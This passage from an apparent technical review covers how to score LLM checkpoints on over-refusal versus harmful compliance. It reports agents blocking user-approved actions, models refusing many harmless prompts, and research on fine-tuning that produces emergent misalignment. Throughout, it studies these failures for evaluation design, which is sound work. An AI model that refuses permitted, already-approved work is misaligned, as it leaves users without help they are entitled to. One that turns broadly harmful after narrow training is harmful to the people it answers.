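Each of seven models ran in three set-ups. The baseline prompt told the agent to proceed efficiently and without delay. The second set-up used a cautionary instruction to avoid guessing unclear details and, before sensitive operations, to make sure the user wanted to proceed. The third added a runtime check on the agent's tool calls, much like the gate in NOMOS. This check looks for missing details, uses a separate model to judge whether the user has approved the action, and afterwards confirms that the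 action took effect. The table gives the safety, usability and informed refusal rates as percentages.

| Model | Baseline | Cautionary instruction | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 79.2 / 79.7 | 83.3 / 4.2 / 93.5 | 90.0 / 91.7 / 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3 / 70.8 / 83.1 | 77.5 / 79.2 / 86.7 | 90.0 / 83.3 / 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 91.7 / 49.2 | 63.3 / 83.3 / 68.8 | 87.5 / 75.0 / 100 |
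| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 / 25.0 / 95.0 | 75.8 / 4.2 / 96.5 | 90.8 / 75.0 / 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 / 29.2 / 95.6 | 75.8 / 8.3 / 98.2 | 90.0 / 79.2 / 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 45.8 / 84.3 | 81.7 / 62.5 / 79.4 | 90.8 / 91.7 / 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2 / 54.2 / 77.0 | 77.5 / 66.7 / 75.2 | 88.3 / 83.3 / 100 |

The cautionary instruction raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 53.3% to 83.3%, the highest that any model reached without the runtime check. It also cut GPT-4o's usability rate from 79.2% to 4.2%, or from 19 of the 24 safe cases completed to one. If a team chose by safety rate alone among the 14 combinations of model and prompt tested without that check, it would pick an agent that almost never does what its user has already approved.

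Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar problem without the instruction. It blocked 61.7% of the hazardous cases and failed to complete 70.8% of the safe ones, so it was no more likely to act when it had permission.

Both Gemini models and GPT-5.4-mini improved on both measures with the instruction, so a model can become more cautious without becoming less usable. But their gains on the safe cases were small and could be luck. GPT-5.4-mini completed two more than before, Gemini 2.5 Flash three more and Gemini 2.5 Pro four more.

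With only 24 safe cases, the usability rates are imprecise. GPT-4o's 4.2% is one case, and its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 20%. That interval assumes the cases are independent, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian made their 144 cases from 24 originals and five paraphrases of each, so the safe cases are probably four situations, each worded six ways. The fall from 19 cases to one is too large to attribute to chance, but it may reflect something particular to those four situations.

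Every model had its highest safety rate with the runtime check, and every model except Llama also had its highest usability rate. Some of the gain in usability may come from the prompt. In that set-up, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian told the agent not to ask for confirmation again if the user had already given it. GPT-4o and the Claude models had been making that mistake. They did not test the instruction without the runtime check. The informed refusal rate of 100% follows from the design, because the program can't block a call without stating what is missing. They attribute the hazardous cases that the check did not block to agents that had declined on their own before calling a tool. If they are right, the safety rate counts some harmless outcomes as failures.

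### Damaging the evidence instead

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, start with a question that a document answers and then damage the question or the document, for instance by adding a contradictory figure or removing a name. They test how models handle unreliable information rather than harmful requests, but a model can make the same two errors. It can refuse a question that is still answerable after slight damage, or answer one that heavier damage has made unanswerable.

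The single-document version has 1,600 cases, made from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study could answer before the damage. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the answerable questions and wrongly answered 4.3% of the unanswerable ones. For o4-mini, the figures were 17.8% and 21.5%. About a third of the cases were answerable, so GPT-4o made the wrong decision in roughly 24% of all cases and o4-mini in roughly 20%. A single error rate would make the two look similar, although GPT-4o's users would mostly encounter unnecessary refusals and o4-mini's users would mostly encounter invented answers.

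Elsewhere, the paper reports that GPT-4o refused 88.4% of unanswerable questions, which would mean it failed to refuse nearly 12% of them. It would still refuse answerable questions three and a half times as often as o4-mini.

### What a refusal label leaves out

Many replies fall between a full answer and a refusal. Suppose a checkpoint fully answers 80 of 100 harmless requests, refuses five, and gives cautious half-answers to the other 15. Its refusal rate on harmless requests (B) is 5% if the judge counts half-answers as compliance and 20% if it counts them as refusals. This choice alone can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints.

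Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) record degrees of compliance in a different test also called *RefusalBench*. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one linked to a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. On the riskiest versions, nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help, which a simple "refused" or "complied" label would not capture.

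The same study shows that an overall refusal rate is a poor measure of judgement. Across 19 models, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. Grok 4.20, the model whose refusals best followed the level of risk, ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

A reply can also be a safe completion, like those that OpenAI's training method rewards. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, measures both how often a model refuses and how much safe, general guidance it gives, using 31,920 harmless health prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones.

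*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 40 tests of language models. A reply of "I do not know" passes its tests for invented facts but fails its tests for over-refusal. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but a checkpoint that has become less confident will do better on the first kind of test and worse on the second. Its B will therefore rise even though it has not become more cautious about harm.

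When an agent stops for a good reason, the user needs to know what is missing to get it to continue. A message like "I need the bonus amount and a justification" is more useful than "I need more information." Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's informed refusal rate is the share of blocked hazardous cases in which the model says what was missing. At baseline, it was 49.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 95% for the Claude models. Because the rate covers only hazardous cases, the Claude models' clear explanations did not raise their usability rates.

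B also doesn't show whether refusals depend on wording. Suppose a test has six wordings of each request, and two checkpoints each refuse 5% of the prompts. One may refuse all six wordings of 5% of the requests, while the other refuses one wording of 30% of them. Users of the second checkpoint will run into refusals on far more topics, but unlike users of the first, they can usually get an answer by rephrasing.

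In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B on about 10,000 prompts, made by rewording 2,000 from earlier over-refusal tests. Each model refused about 4.7% of them. The researchers compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They scored each refusal by how much the model's internal representations of the words, and the probabilities it gave them, differed between the refused and accepted prompts. By this measure, 40.88% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, compared with 0.40% of Qwen's.

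That hundredfold gap overstates the difference between the models. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with standard deviations below 0.04, and the threshold for "severe" was 0.75. This modest difference in averages put two-fifths of Mistral's refusals above the threshold and almost none of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues also accepted rewordings only loosely similar to the original, and they identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't". A team could learn more from a simpler figure, the share of requests for which the model's decision changes between careful paraphrases. Measuring it requires only a judge and a few hundred requests, each worded in several ways.

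### When refusing a "harmless" prompt is defensible

Some of the prompts in these tests may deserve a refusal. Zhou and colleagues found many unsafe prompts among those OR-Bench had kept as safe. They also criticise ORFuzz, a program that generates over-refusal tests automatically. Almost half of its prompts ask the model to repeat a sentence, which is often malicious. A model is arguably right to refuse to repeat a malicious sentence, but the test counts this as an over-refusal.

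Mislabelled prompts matter most when B is low. If a share m of the "harmless" prompts is really harmful, the test measures

measured B = (1 − m) × true B + m × H

With m = 5%, a checkpoint with a true B of 2% and an H of 95% has a measured B of 6.7%, and most of the refusals counted in that figure are correct. Another checkpoint with the same true B but an H of only 70% has a measured B of 5.4%, so it looks better on this metric even though it refuses fewer harmful requests.

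Benchmark designers have answered this objection in several ways. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's safe prompts by hand, which leaves less room for error. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), disagreement over XSTest is likely mainly in a narrow band of safe but sensitive prompts, such as questions on the border between public and private information. Zhou and colleagues have several models reason about each new prompt and score its harmfulness, and they discard any that seem unsafe or ambiguous. Muhamed and colleagues keep a case only if every model on their checking panel approves it. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from their single-document test and 88.3% of one from their multi-document test. These filters remove obvious mistakes, but models with similar training may miss the same errors.

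*OR-Bench* also relies on its definition of over-refusal as refusing "even when a safe and plausible answer is possible". For example, a shop owner might ask about popular shoplifting methods. The model can't verify that the person owns a shop, but it can describe what staff should watch for without coaching a thief. The label therefore depends more on whether a safe answer exists than on the user's intentions. That seems the right standard for a general assistant, but it doesn't allow for refusals that a company's own policy requires. A bank might reasonably stop its customer-service model from discussing shoplifting at all.

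A team choosing a checkpoint can settle most of these disputes by reading the refused prompts. A checkpoint with a B of 10% on XSTest's 250 safe prompts has refused only 25 of them. A reviewer who doesn't know which checkpoint refused which prompt can read every prompt that any candidate refused and remove those that should have been refused. The team can then recompute B for every candidate on the remaining prompts.

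## Combining safety and helpfulness in one score

A team with forty checkpoints has a B and an H for each, but needs a single score per checkpoint to sort them. A quick way to test a formula for that score is to apply it to the always-refuse policy, for which B and H are both 100%. The result is the score a model can earn without answering anything.

### What refusing everything scores

Let π be the share of test prompts that are harmful. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the model handles correctly, by refusing harmful ones and answering harmless ones:

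accuracy = πH + (1 − π)(1 − B)

A model that refuses everything has H = B = 1, so its accuracy is π, or 90% on a test where nine in ten prompts are harmful. Balanced accuracy averages H and 1 − B without weighting them by π, which gives this model 50%. The margin H − B, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so both scores rank models identically. But J gives the always-refuse model 0, which is harder to mistake for a passable result than 50%. The harmonic and geometric means both multiply H by 1 − B, so they are zero whenever either factor is zero.

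F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the aim is to refuse harmful prompts, precision is the share of the model's refusals that were of harmful prompts, πH / [πH + (1 − π)B], and recall is H. Combining them gives

F1 = 2πH / [πH + (1 − π)B + π]

The always-refuse policy has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π).

The table compares the model that refuses everything with a model that answers everything and a real candidate, the version of ALLaM that Zbib and colleagues selected. That version has a B of 16.5% and an H of 92.3%. All scores are out of 100.

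| Score | Refuses everything | Answers everything | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, half the prompts harmful | 50.0 | 50.0 | 87.9 |
| Accuracy, nine in ten harmful | 90.0 | 10.0 | 91.4 |
| Accuracy, AraSafe's mix (10.4% harmful) | 10.4 | 89.6 | 84.4 |
| Balanced accuracy, (H + 1 − B)/2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 87.9 |
| H − B | 0 | 0 | 75.8 |
| Harmonic mean, 2H(1 − B)/(H + 1 − B) | 0 | 0 | 87.7 |
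| Geometric mean, √[H(1 − B)] | 0 | 0 | 87.8 |
| F1, half harmful | 66.7 | 0 | 88.4 |
| F1, nine in ten harmful | 94.7 | 0 | 95.1 |
| F1, AraSafe's mix | 18.8 | 0 | 55.2 |

When nine in ten prompts are harmful, the candidate's F1 is only 0.4 points higher than that of a model that refuses everything. The model that refuses everything scores higher once the harmful share of prompts, π, exceeds (H − B)/(1 − B), where H and B are the candidate's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. That threshold is about 91% here. F1 also gives no direct credit for answering harmless prompts, and among models that refuse at random, it is always higher for the one that refuses more. Accuracy can have the opposite problem. On AraSafe, a model that never refuses scores five points higher than the candidate.

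A formula that gives the always-refuse policy a zero can still score a model that refuses almost everything well above zero. A model with an H of 100% and a B of 90% scores 10 on H − B, 18 on the harmonic mean, 32 on the geometric mean and 55 on balanced accuracy.

The separation d′ is a poor combined score because it leaves out the threshold. It is also undefined when a refusal rate is exactly 100%, because z is then infinite. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* uses a standard correction, which adds half a refusal to each count and one prompt to each total. With that correction, the always-refuse policy gets a d′ of zero only if the harmful and harmless sets are the same size. It would get about −0.56 on AraSafe, or about +0.56 if the set sizes were swapped.

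### How a large weight brings the problem back

A weighted sum lets the team decide how much each error matters:

score = wH + (1 − w)(1 − B)

Accuracy is the special case w = π. The always-refuse policy scores w, so it beats a candidate when

w > (1 − B) / [(1 − B) + (1 − H)]

For the ALLaM candidate, this is 0.835/0.912, or about 0.92.

The choice of checkpoint can go wrong well before that. In each of the five mixed-training runs of the Arabic experiments, H − B picks the checkpoint with the lowest B. A weighted sum with w = 0.9 also includes B, but in four of the five runs it picks the checkpoint with the highest H, just as a score without B would. For ALLaM, the weighted sum picks step 50, while H − B picks step 200, which refuses about half as many harmless prompts.

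Adding more abilities to the average reduces B's weight further. *SLIM* (2026) describes a way to merge several specialised models into one, with the proportions chosen by an average score across five areas, including safety. The safety score counts only refusals of harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen mixture came first of 11 methods on the final tests, although it refused 16.3% of harmless prompts, the highest rate of the 11. When the researchers replaced the safety score with balanced accuracy, the mixture dropped only to second. B now makes up half of one of the five scores, so a ten-point rise in B lowers the average by one point.

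The weight on safety mattered more. According to the method's predictions, cutting it from 1 to 0.75 would shrink the safety-trained model's share of the Llama mixture from 30% to 13%, and cutting it to 0.5 would remove that model from the mixture.

### Deriving the weight from costs

A team can work out w from what each error costs and how often it would occur. Let p be the share of harmful requests in actual use, which may be far below π. Let C be the cost of failing to refuse one harmful request, counted in refused harmless requests. Then

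average cost per request = p(1 − H)C + (1 − p)B

and the model with the lowest cost is the one with the highest weighted sum when

w = pC / (pC + 1 − p)

Suppose a team has to choose between two versions of Qwen 7B from the Arabic experiments. Before DPO, B was 18.6% and H was 92.4%. Afterwards, they were 13.7% and 89.5%. If those rates held in use and one request in a thousand were harmful, a million requests would cost the following, in thousands of refused harmless requests:

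| | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused | Cost if C = 500 (w = 0.33) | Cost if C = 5,000 (w = 0.83) | Cost if C = 12,000 (w = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 76 | 185,814 | 224 | **566** | 1,098 |
| After DPO | 105 | 136,863 | **189** | 662 | 1,397 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 999,000 | 999 | 999 | **999** |

The version before DPO becomes the better choice when C exceeds about 1,700. If only one request in ten thousand were harmful, that threshold would rise to about 16,900, so a team can't set the weight based on severity alone.

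Above a C of about 10,700, refusing everything gets the best score. The formula is still working as intended. If the weights are right, neither version is worth releasing, and the team needs a better model. But a team that picks a high weight because safety sounds important gets the same ranking without having decided that one harmful answer is as bad as 10,700 refusals.

C must also be averaged over all responses in which the model fails to refuse. In the Arabic audit, 25 of 44 such responses gave harmful help. If each harmful response carries a penalty of 5,000 and the others carry none, C is about 2,800.

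### Why people disagree about the costs

Nobody has a good figure for C. Most harmful answers probably lead to nothing, so the average depends on a few rare and very bad outcomes, and reasonable people's estimates of those can differ by a factor of a hundred. Zbib and colleagues leave it to the deployer to set the target based on its own costs.

Wrong refusals also vary in how much harm they do, although the formula gives them all a weight of one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which is about models refusing to help security staff, warns that training against harmful compliance alone "may reduce apparent risk while increasing real-world harm". A refusal that leaves a hospital's network open to attack should be counted as harm, like a harmful answer. Weidener and colleagues point out that a wrong refusal also does more damage when a model runs a chain of protein-design steps, because refusing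 one step ends the whole job.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the single weight with five properties of a request: how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky the attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to ask. The paper applies three example policies to combinations of these properties, and two companies that agree on every property could still refuse different requests if their policies differ.

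A team can handle some of this by estimating p, C and the loss from a refusal separately for each kind of request and adding up the results. It can then repeat the calculation over the range of losses its members would defend. If the same checkpoint scores best across that range, the team can choose it without settling the disagreement.

### The scores that published work uses

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, compare defences against jailbreaks by

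λ × attack success rate + (1 − λ) × over-refusal rate

where lower is better. They use λ = 0.5, which gives the always-refuse policy a score of 50, worse than all 27 results they report. But they recommend a λ of 0.7 to 0.9 for areas such as healthcare and children's products. At 0.9, the always-refuse policy scores 10 and beats all 27.

The real models are affected too. For Mistral 7B, with λ at 0.9, a defence called NPO, which refused 68% of the harmless prompts, would score higher than the paper's own method, which refused 21%. Those prompts come from tests designed to provoke refusals, so both rates would be lower in ordinary use. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a λ of 0.9 would make one harmful answer count as much as about 9,000 refusals of harmless requests. Even with the "equal" weighting of 0.5, it would count as much as 999.

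*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) scores models on XSTest by their share of wrong decisions across its 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. A model that refuses everything is wrong 56% of the time, and one that answers everything is wrong 44% of the time, so this score slightly favours the model with no safeguards.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 to score models on 500 everyday requests and 313 harmful ones. A model that refused everything would score 55.6, higher than four of the 24 published results. With 100 everyday requests instead of 500, it would score 86. One version of Qwen3-8B refused 71.8% of the everyday requests and 98.5% of the harmful ones, for an F1 of 62.9. Another refused 11.0% of the everyday requests and 40.7% of the harmful ones, for an F1 of 51.4. Subtracting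 the everyday refusal rate from the harmful one (H − B) reverses their order, with scores of 26.7 and 29.7. The paper's own method had an F1 between 86.5 and 91.0 and would rank first under either formula.

Harmonic means are stricter, but they can miss a failure that was averaged away before it entered the formula. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, use a harmonic mean to combine safety, reasoning and 100 minus over-refusal. Their over-refusal figure is a plain average over five tests. One version of Qwen3-4B refused 79% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, but its average over-refusal was only 23%, and its combined score was a respectable 82.6. A model could refuse every prompt in one of the five tests and lose only 20 points on the over-refusal component.

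*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents by the harmonic mean of their score on harmless tasks and 100 minus their harm score. With a guard called ToolSafe, the harm score of an agent built on Kimi 2.5 fell from 36.9 to 6.6, but its combined score also fell, from 74.6 to 68.7. These scores imply that its score on harmless tasks dropped from about 91 to 54. An agent that does nothing gets a combined score of zero only if doing nothing passes none of the harmless tasks. If it passed 38% of them, as the empty agent did on τ-bench, its combined score would be 55.

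A version of this problem arises in *ChemTriage* (2026), where models review plans for making chemicals and can approve, escalate or reject each one. A model that escalates everything catches every plan that needs a second look, so the paper also reports Youden's J for the choice between approving and escalating, which is zero for such a model.

Weidener and colleagues also use J, subtracting the refusal rate on ordinary protein-design tasks from the rate on the riskiest ones. J reflects a change that H would not. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused all of the riskiest tasks, but J fell from 0.67 for 4.6 to 0.23 for 4.7 because refusals of the ordinary tasks rose from 33% to 77%.

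Even with a sound formula, the score depends on which prompts the team labels harmful. The riskiest tasks in that study still describe legitimate research, so it is debatable whether a model should refuse them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of them and 3.8% of the ordinary tasks, for a J of 0.13, which the researchers class as poor. They also wrote 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, and Gemini refused those 96% of the time. If these were the harmful set, its J would be 0.92.

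## Choosing by limits and by the trade-off curve

In a single score, a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on the other. A team that doesn't want this can keep B and H separate, and either set a limit on one and choose by the other, or choose among the best available combinations of the two. Some of these rules reject a model that refuses everything, while others keep it as a candidate or even select it.

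### Running the rules on six checkpoints

Suppose a training run has left six checkpoints, the last of which has collapsed into the always-refuse policy.

| Checkpoint | B (%) | H (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 7 | 89 |
| 3 | 11 | 94 |
| 4 | 16 | 92 |
| 5 | 25 | 98 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 |

One rule is to set a limit on harm and choose the most helpful checkpoint that meets it. If H must be at least 90%, checkpoints 3 to 6 pass, and checkpoint 3 has the lowest B. The opposite rule is to set a limit on B and choose the safest checkpoint that meets it. If B can be at most 10%, only checkpoints 1 and 2 pass, and checkpoint 2 has the higher H.

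Under strict priority (lexicographic ordering), the team ranks the checkpoints by the more important measure and uses the other only to break ties, without setting a limit on either. The team chooses checkpoint 6 if safety comes first and checkpoint 1 if helpfulness does. Checkpoint 1 fails to refuse a fifth of the harmful requests.

A team can also start from the Pareto front, which excludes any checkpoint that another checkpoint beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. Checkpoint 3 has a lower B and a higher H than checkpoint 4, so checkpoint 4 is excluded and the other five remain. On a plot with B on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, these five form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The team still has to choose one of them.

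Someone choosing by eye would probably take checkpoint 3, because moving to checkpoint 5 adds 14 points to B and improves H by only 4. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) describes choosing by eye among fast substitutes for a slow simulation. The reason it gives is that automatic methods can be sensitive to sampling noise and small changes in the trade-off curve.

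The automatic methods pick the checkpoint at the bend, or knee, of the curve. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) defines the knee as the point farthest from a straight line between the two ends of the front, after rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 1. The distance is then proportional to rescaled H minus rescaled B, which is 0.90 − 0.22 = 0.68 for checkpoint 5 and 0.70 − 0.07 = 0.63 for checkpoint 3, so the knee is at checkpoint 5. If the team first deletes checkpoint 6, which is useless, the line ends at checkpoint 5 instead and the knee moves to checkpoint 3, which has less than half the B of checkpoint 5.

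Hypervolume summarises a front in one number. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses it to compare the fronts of different training set-ups. With two measures, it is the area between the front and a corner representing bad results. A team could choose the checkpoint with the largest area between it and the corner. If the corner is at the worst possible values, that area is H × (1 − B), and checkpoint 3 has the largest, at 0.84. The team could also choose the checkpoint whose removal would shrink the total area most, which is checkpoint 5.

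The always-refuse policy covers no area when the corner is at the worst possible values, as it is in *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026). Some papers place the corner slightly farther out. *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (2026) puts it at 1.1 on both rescaled measures. If the same corner were used for B and 1 − H, the always-refuse policy would cover an area of 0.11.

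| Rule | Checkpoints still in the running | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| H at least 90%, then lowest B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| H at least 99%, then lowest B | 6 | 6 |
| B at most 10%, then highest H | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Strict priority on safety | all | 6 |
| Strict priority on helpfulness | all | 1 |
| Pareto front, by eye | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | probably 3 |
| Pareto front, bend in the curve | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 |
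| Pareto front, bend after deleting checkpoint 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 |
| Pareto front, largest area alone | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 |

### Why Pareto filtering keeps the always-refuse policy

No model can refuse more than 100% of harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything stays on the trade-off curve unless another candidate also refuses every harmful request and refuses fewer harmless ones. A model that fails to refuse one harmful request in a thousand can't remove it from the curve, even if it answers every harmless request.

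A model that displaces the always-refuse policy from the trade-off curve may be little better. In the refusal-only run of Qwen 3B by Zbib and colleagues, H first reached 100% at step 30, when B was 82.8%. That checkpoint would replace the always-refuse policy at the end of the curve.

A model that refuses everything is no longer on the trade-off curve if a useful candidate also gets a perfect safety score. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) compares policies that decide which tool an agent should use and when it should not act. One policy, schema match, took no unsafe actions and succeeded on 55.9% of all requests. An agent that never acted would be equally safe but succeed on no requests, so it would not be on the curve.

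Pareto filtering works well in the same comparison. A policy called "direct" acted on 73.1% of requests, succeeded on 57.8% and did something unsafe on 0.50%. Its conservative version acted on only 43.9%, succeeded on 37.8% and did something unsafe on 0.62%. Filtering removes the conservative version because it succeeded less often and was no safer. If it had done something unsafe on 0.49% of requests, filtering would have kept it alongside "direct", even though it completed about a third fewer requests.

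Applying a limit on B before working out the front solves this problem. In the invented list, a cap of 50% removes only checkpoint 6. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) follows this order when selecting corrected actions for training an agent. It first discards candidates that fall below set thresholds, including ones for usefulness and over-refusal, which removes those that only refuse. It then finds the front and ranks the remaining candidates by a weighted sum, with an extra penalty for the largest shortfall on any one measure.

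*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which describes a way to make models refuse chosen categories of request, marks the limit on the trade-off curve. It treats only the region where B is at most 10% as fit for deployment. One rival method reaches a similar H, but only when B is above 22%.

### Requiring a minimum H

Zbib and colleagues used the first of these rules. They chose the candidate with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90%, then repeated the choice with targets of 85% and 95%. The table gives the lowest B, in per cent, for each target.

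| Target | ALLaM | Fanar | Llama | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H at least 85% | 16.5 | 9.4 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 18.6 |
| H at least 90% | 16.5 | 14.0 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 18.6 |
| H at least 95% | 39.9 | none | 31.2 | 30.4 | 27.3 |

Raising the H target from 85% to 90% does not change B for four of the models, because their best candidates already had an H above 90%. Raising it to 95% adds between 7.8 and 23.4 points to B and leaves Fanar, which had barely reached 90%, with no candidate. The table seems to omit a Qwen 7B checkpoint with a B of 26.1% and an H of 95.3%, but including it would change the results only slightly.

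ALLaM's jump of 23.4 points shows the main weakness of a hard limit. Another version of ALLaM, with a B of 24.3% and an H of 94.8%, refused 1,189 of the 1,254 harmful prompts, three short of the 1,192 that the limit required. The rule therefore selects a checkpoint that refuses about 1,700 more harmless prompts. Three prompts would barely change a weighted score. Repeating the choice at several targets, as Zbib and colleagues did, helps a team notice such jumps.

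The rule's result also depends on which checkpoints the team considers. The table covers only the mixed-trained models, but step 10 of Qwen 7B's refusal-only run was practically as good as the winning mixed-trained candidate. Later in that run, the model collapsed into refusing almost everything. A run that ends this way can still contain a usable checkpoint, and a limit on B would help the team find it.

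### Limiting unnecessary braking

A driving model can avoid hitting anyone by never moving. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained driving models for two situations: a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and a junction with stop signs. They also tested each model in control scenes where it should keep driving because the parked vehicle hides nobody or the stop sign applies to the other road.

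For the stop-sign task, a checkpoint was eligible only if its rate of unnecessary braking was no more than 5 percentage points above the base model's. It also had to start moving again in at least 90% of cases, stop too early in no more than 10%, and keep its error on ordinary driving within 1.1 times the base model's. The selected checkpoint was the eligible one that most often stopped before the line. For AutoVLA, one of the models, the rate of stopping before the line rose from 10.0% to 89.7% on the final test, while unnecessary braking fell from 6.4% to 3.6%.

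A limit relative to the base model works only if the base model behaves reasonably, and LAW, a third model used only for the pedestrian task, did not. Before the new training, it avoided a collision in 96.7% of the critical test moments, but it braked unnecessarily at every test point in the control scenes. When it controlled a simulated car, it hit no pedestrians but never got past the crossing point. Its rate of unnecessary braking was already 100%, so a limit of 0.05 above that rate would have excluded no checkpoints.

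For the pedestrian task, Luo and colleagues instead capped unnecessary braking at 10%, a limit LAW's base model exceeds. Under their rule, a checkpoint that meets the limit replaces a current model that doesn't, even if the checkpoint has more collisions. After five rounds of training, LAW's collision-free rate had fallen to 79.1%, so a team looking only at collisions would have kept the base model. But unnecessary braking had also fallen, to 0.6%, and planned progress in the control scenes had risen from 11% to 87% of an expert driver's.

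The cap did not catch every form of excessive caution. When Luo and colleagues left the control scenes out of the training data for ReCogDrive, another of the models, its collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. Unnecessary braking rose to only 5.0%, well within the cap, but progress in the control scenes fell from 67% to 22%. The braking measure covers only the first half-second of the planned route, so a model can pass by planning to slow down slightly later. A minimum for progress would have ruled this model out. They did set one for a later stage of training, in which the models controlled a simulated car.

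### Stopping before misalignment appears

Developers can also use limits to decide how long to train. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, using two random seeds, and trained matching versions on secure code for comparison.

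At each of about eight checkpoints per run, the model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and an AI judge scored how well aligned the completions were. The researchers then looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model did not score significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. In effect, they set a limit on harm and then looked for the best task performance within it, since later checkpoints had usually learned more of the task.

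Seven runs became misaligned. The table shows the last safe step out of 40 and how much of the task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Task performance kept (%) | Last safe step | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100.0 | 8 | 200 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100.0 | 32 | 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 98.5 | 36 | 200 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.6 | 24 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.3 | 8 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.2 | 28 | 200 |
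| Qwen3-235B | 75.1 | 12 | 200 |

In five of the seven runs, stopping training before the model became misaligned kept at least 90% of task performance. Choosing by safety alone could select the model at step 0, which is not yet misaligned but has learned nothing from the training.

"Not significantly worse" is a convenient but risky limit, because with a smaller test, fewer differences are significant and more checkpoints pass. The result also depends on which harm the team measures. Schreiber and Goldstein separately tested truthfulness, which declined in 13 runs. In 11 of those, an early enough checkpoint avoided the decline and kept over 90% of task performance. But DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which looks excellent in the table, had learned only 5.9% of the task when its truthfulness began to decline. If a team required both alignment and truthfulness, the count would fall from five of seven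 runs to four.

Early stopping failed when the task itself was close to the harm, since choosing a checkpoint can't separate two things that a model learns together. The researchers also trained 12 models to give reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. None had a checkpoint that avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of task performance.

### Fixing the capability goal first

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that before measuring a fine-tuned model's safety, a team should decide what the model has to be able to do. Otherwise the length of training is arbitrary, and it can change the conclusion. In their experiments, harmful responses generally became more common during the first two epochs and less common later. Researchers who stopped after one epoch could therefore report that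 fine-tuning damages safety, while those who trained for five might find little change.

They also tested choosing by harm alone. They fine-tuned four models on each of four tasks with SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety, and compared the most accurate checkpoint with the least harmful one. Across the 16 combinations, choosing the least harmful checkpoint lowered accuracy by a median of 1.5 points and harmful responses by a median of 1.6 points, which many teams would accept. The worst case was Llama 8B on school mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% to 49.7%, close to the 45.9% it had before fine-tuning, while harmful responses fell only from 3.2% to 2.5%.

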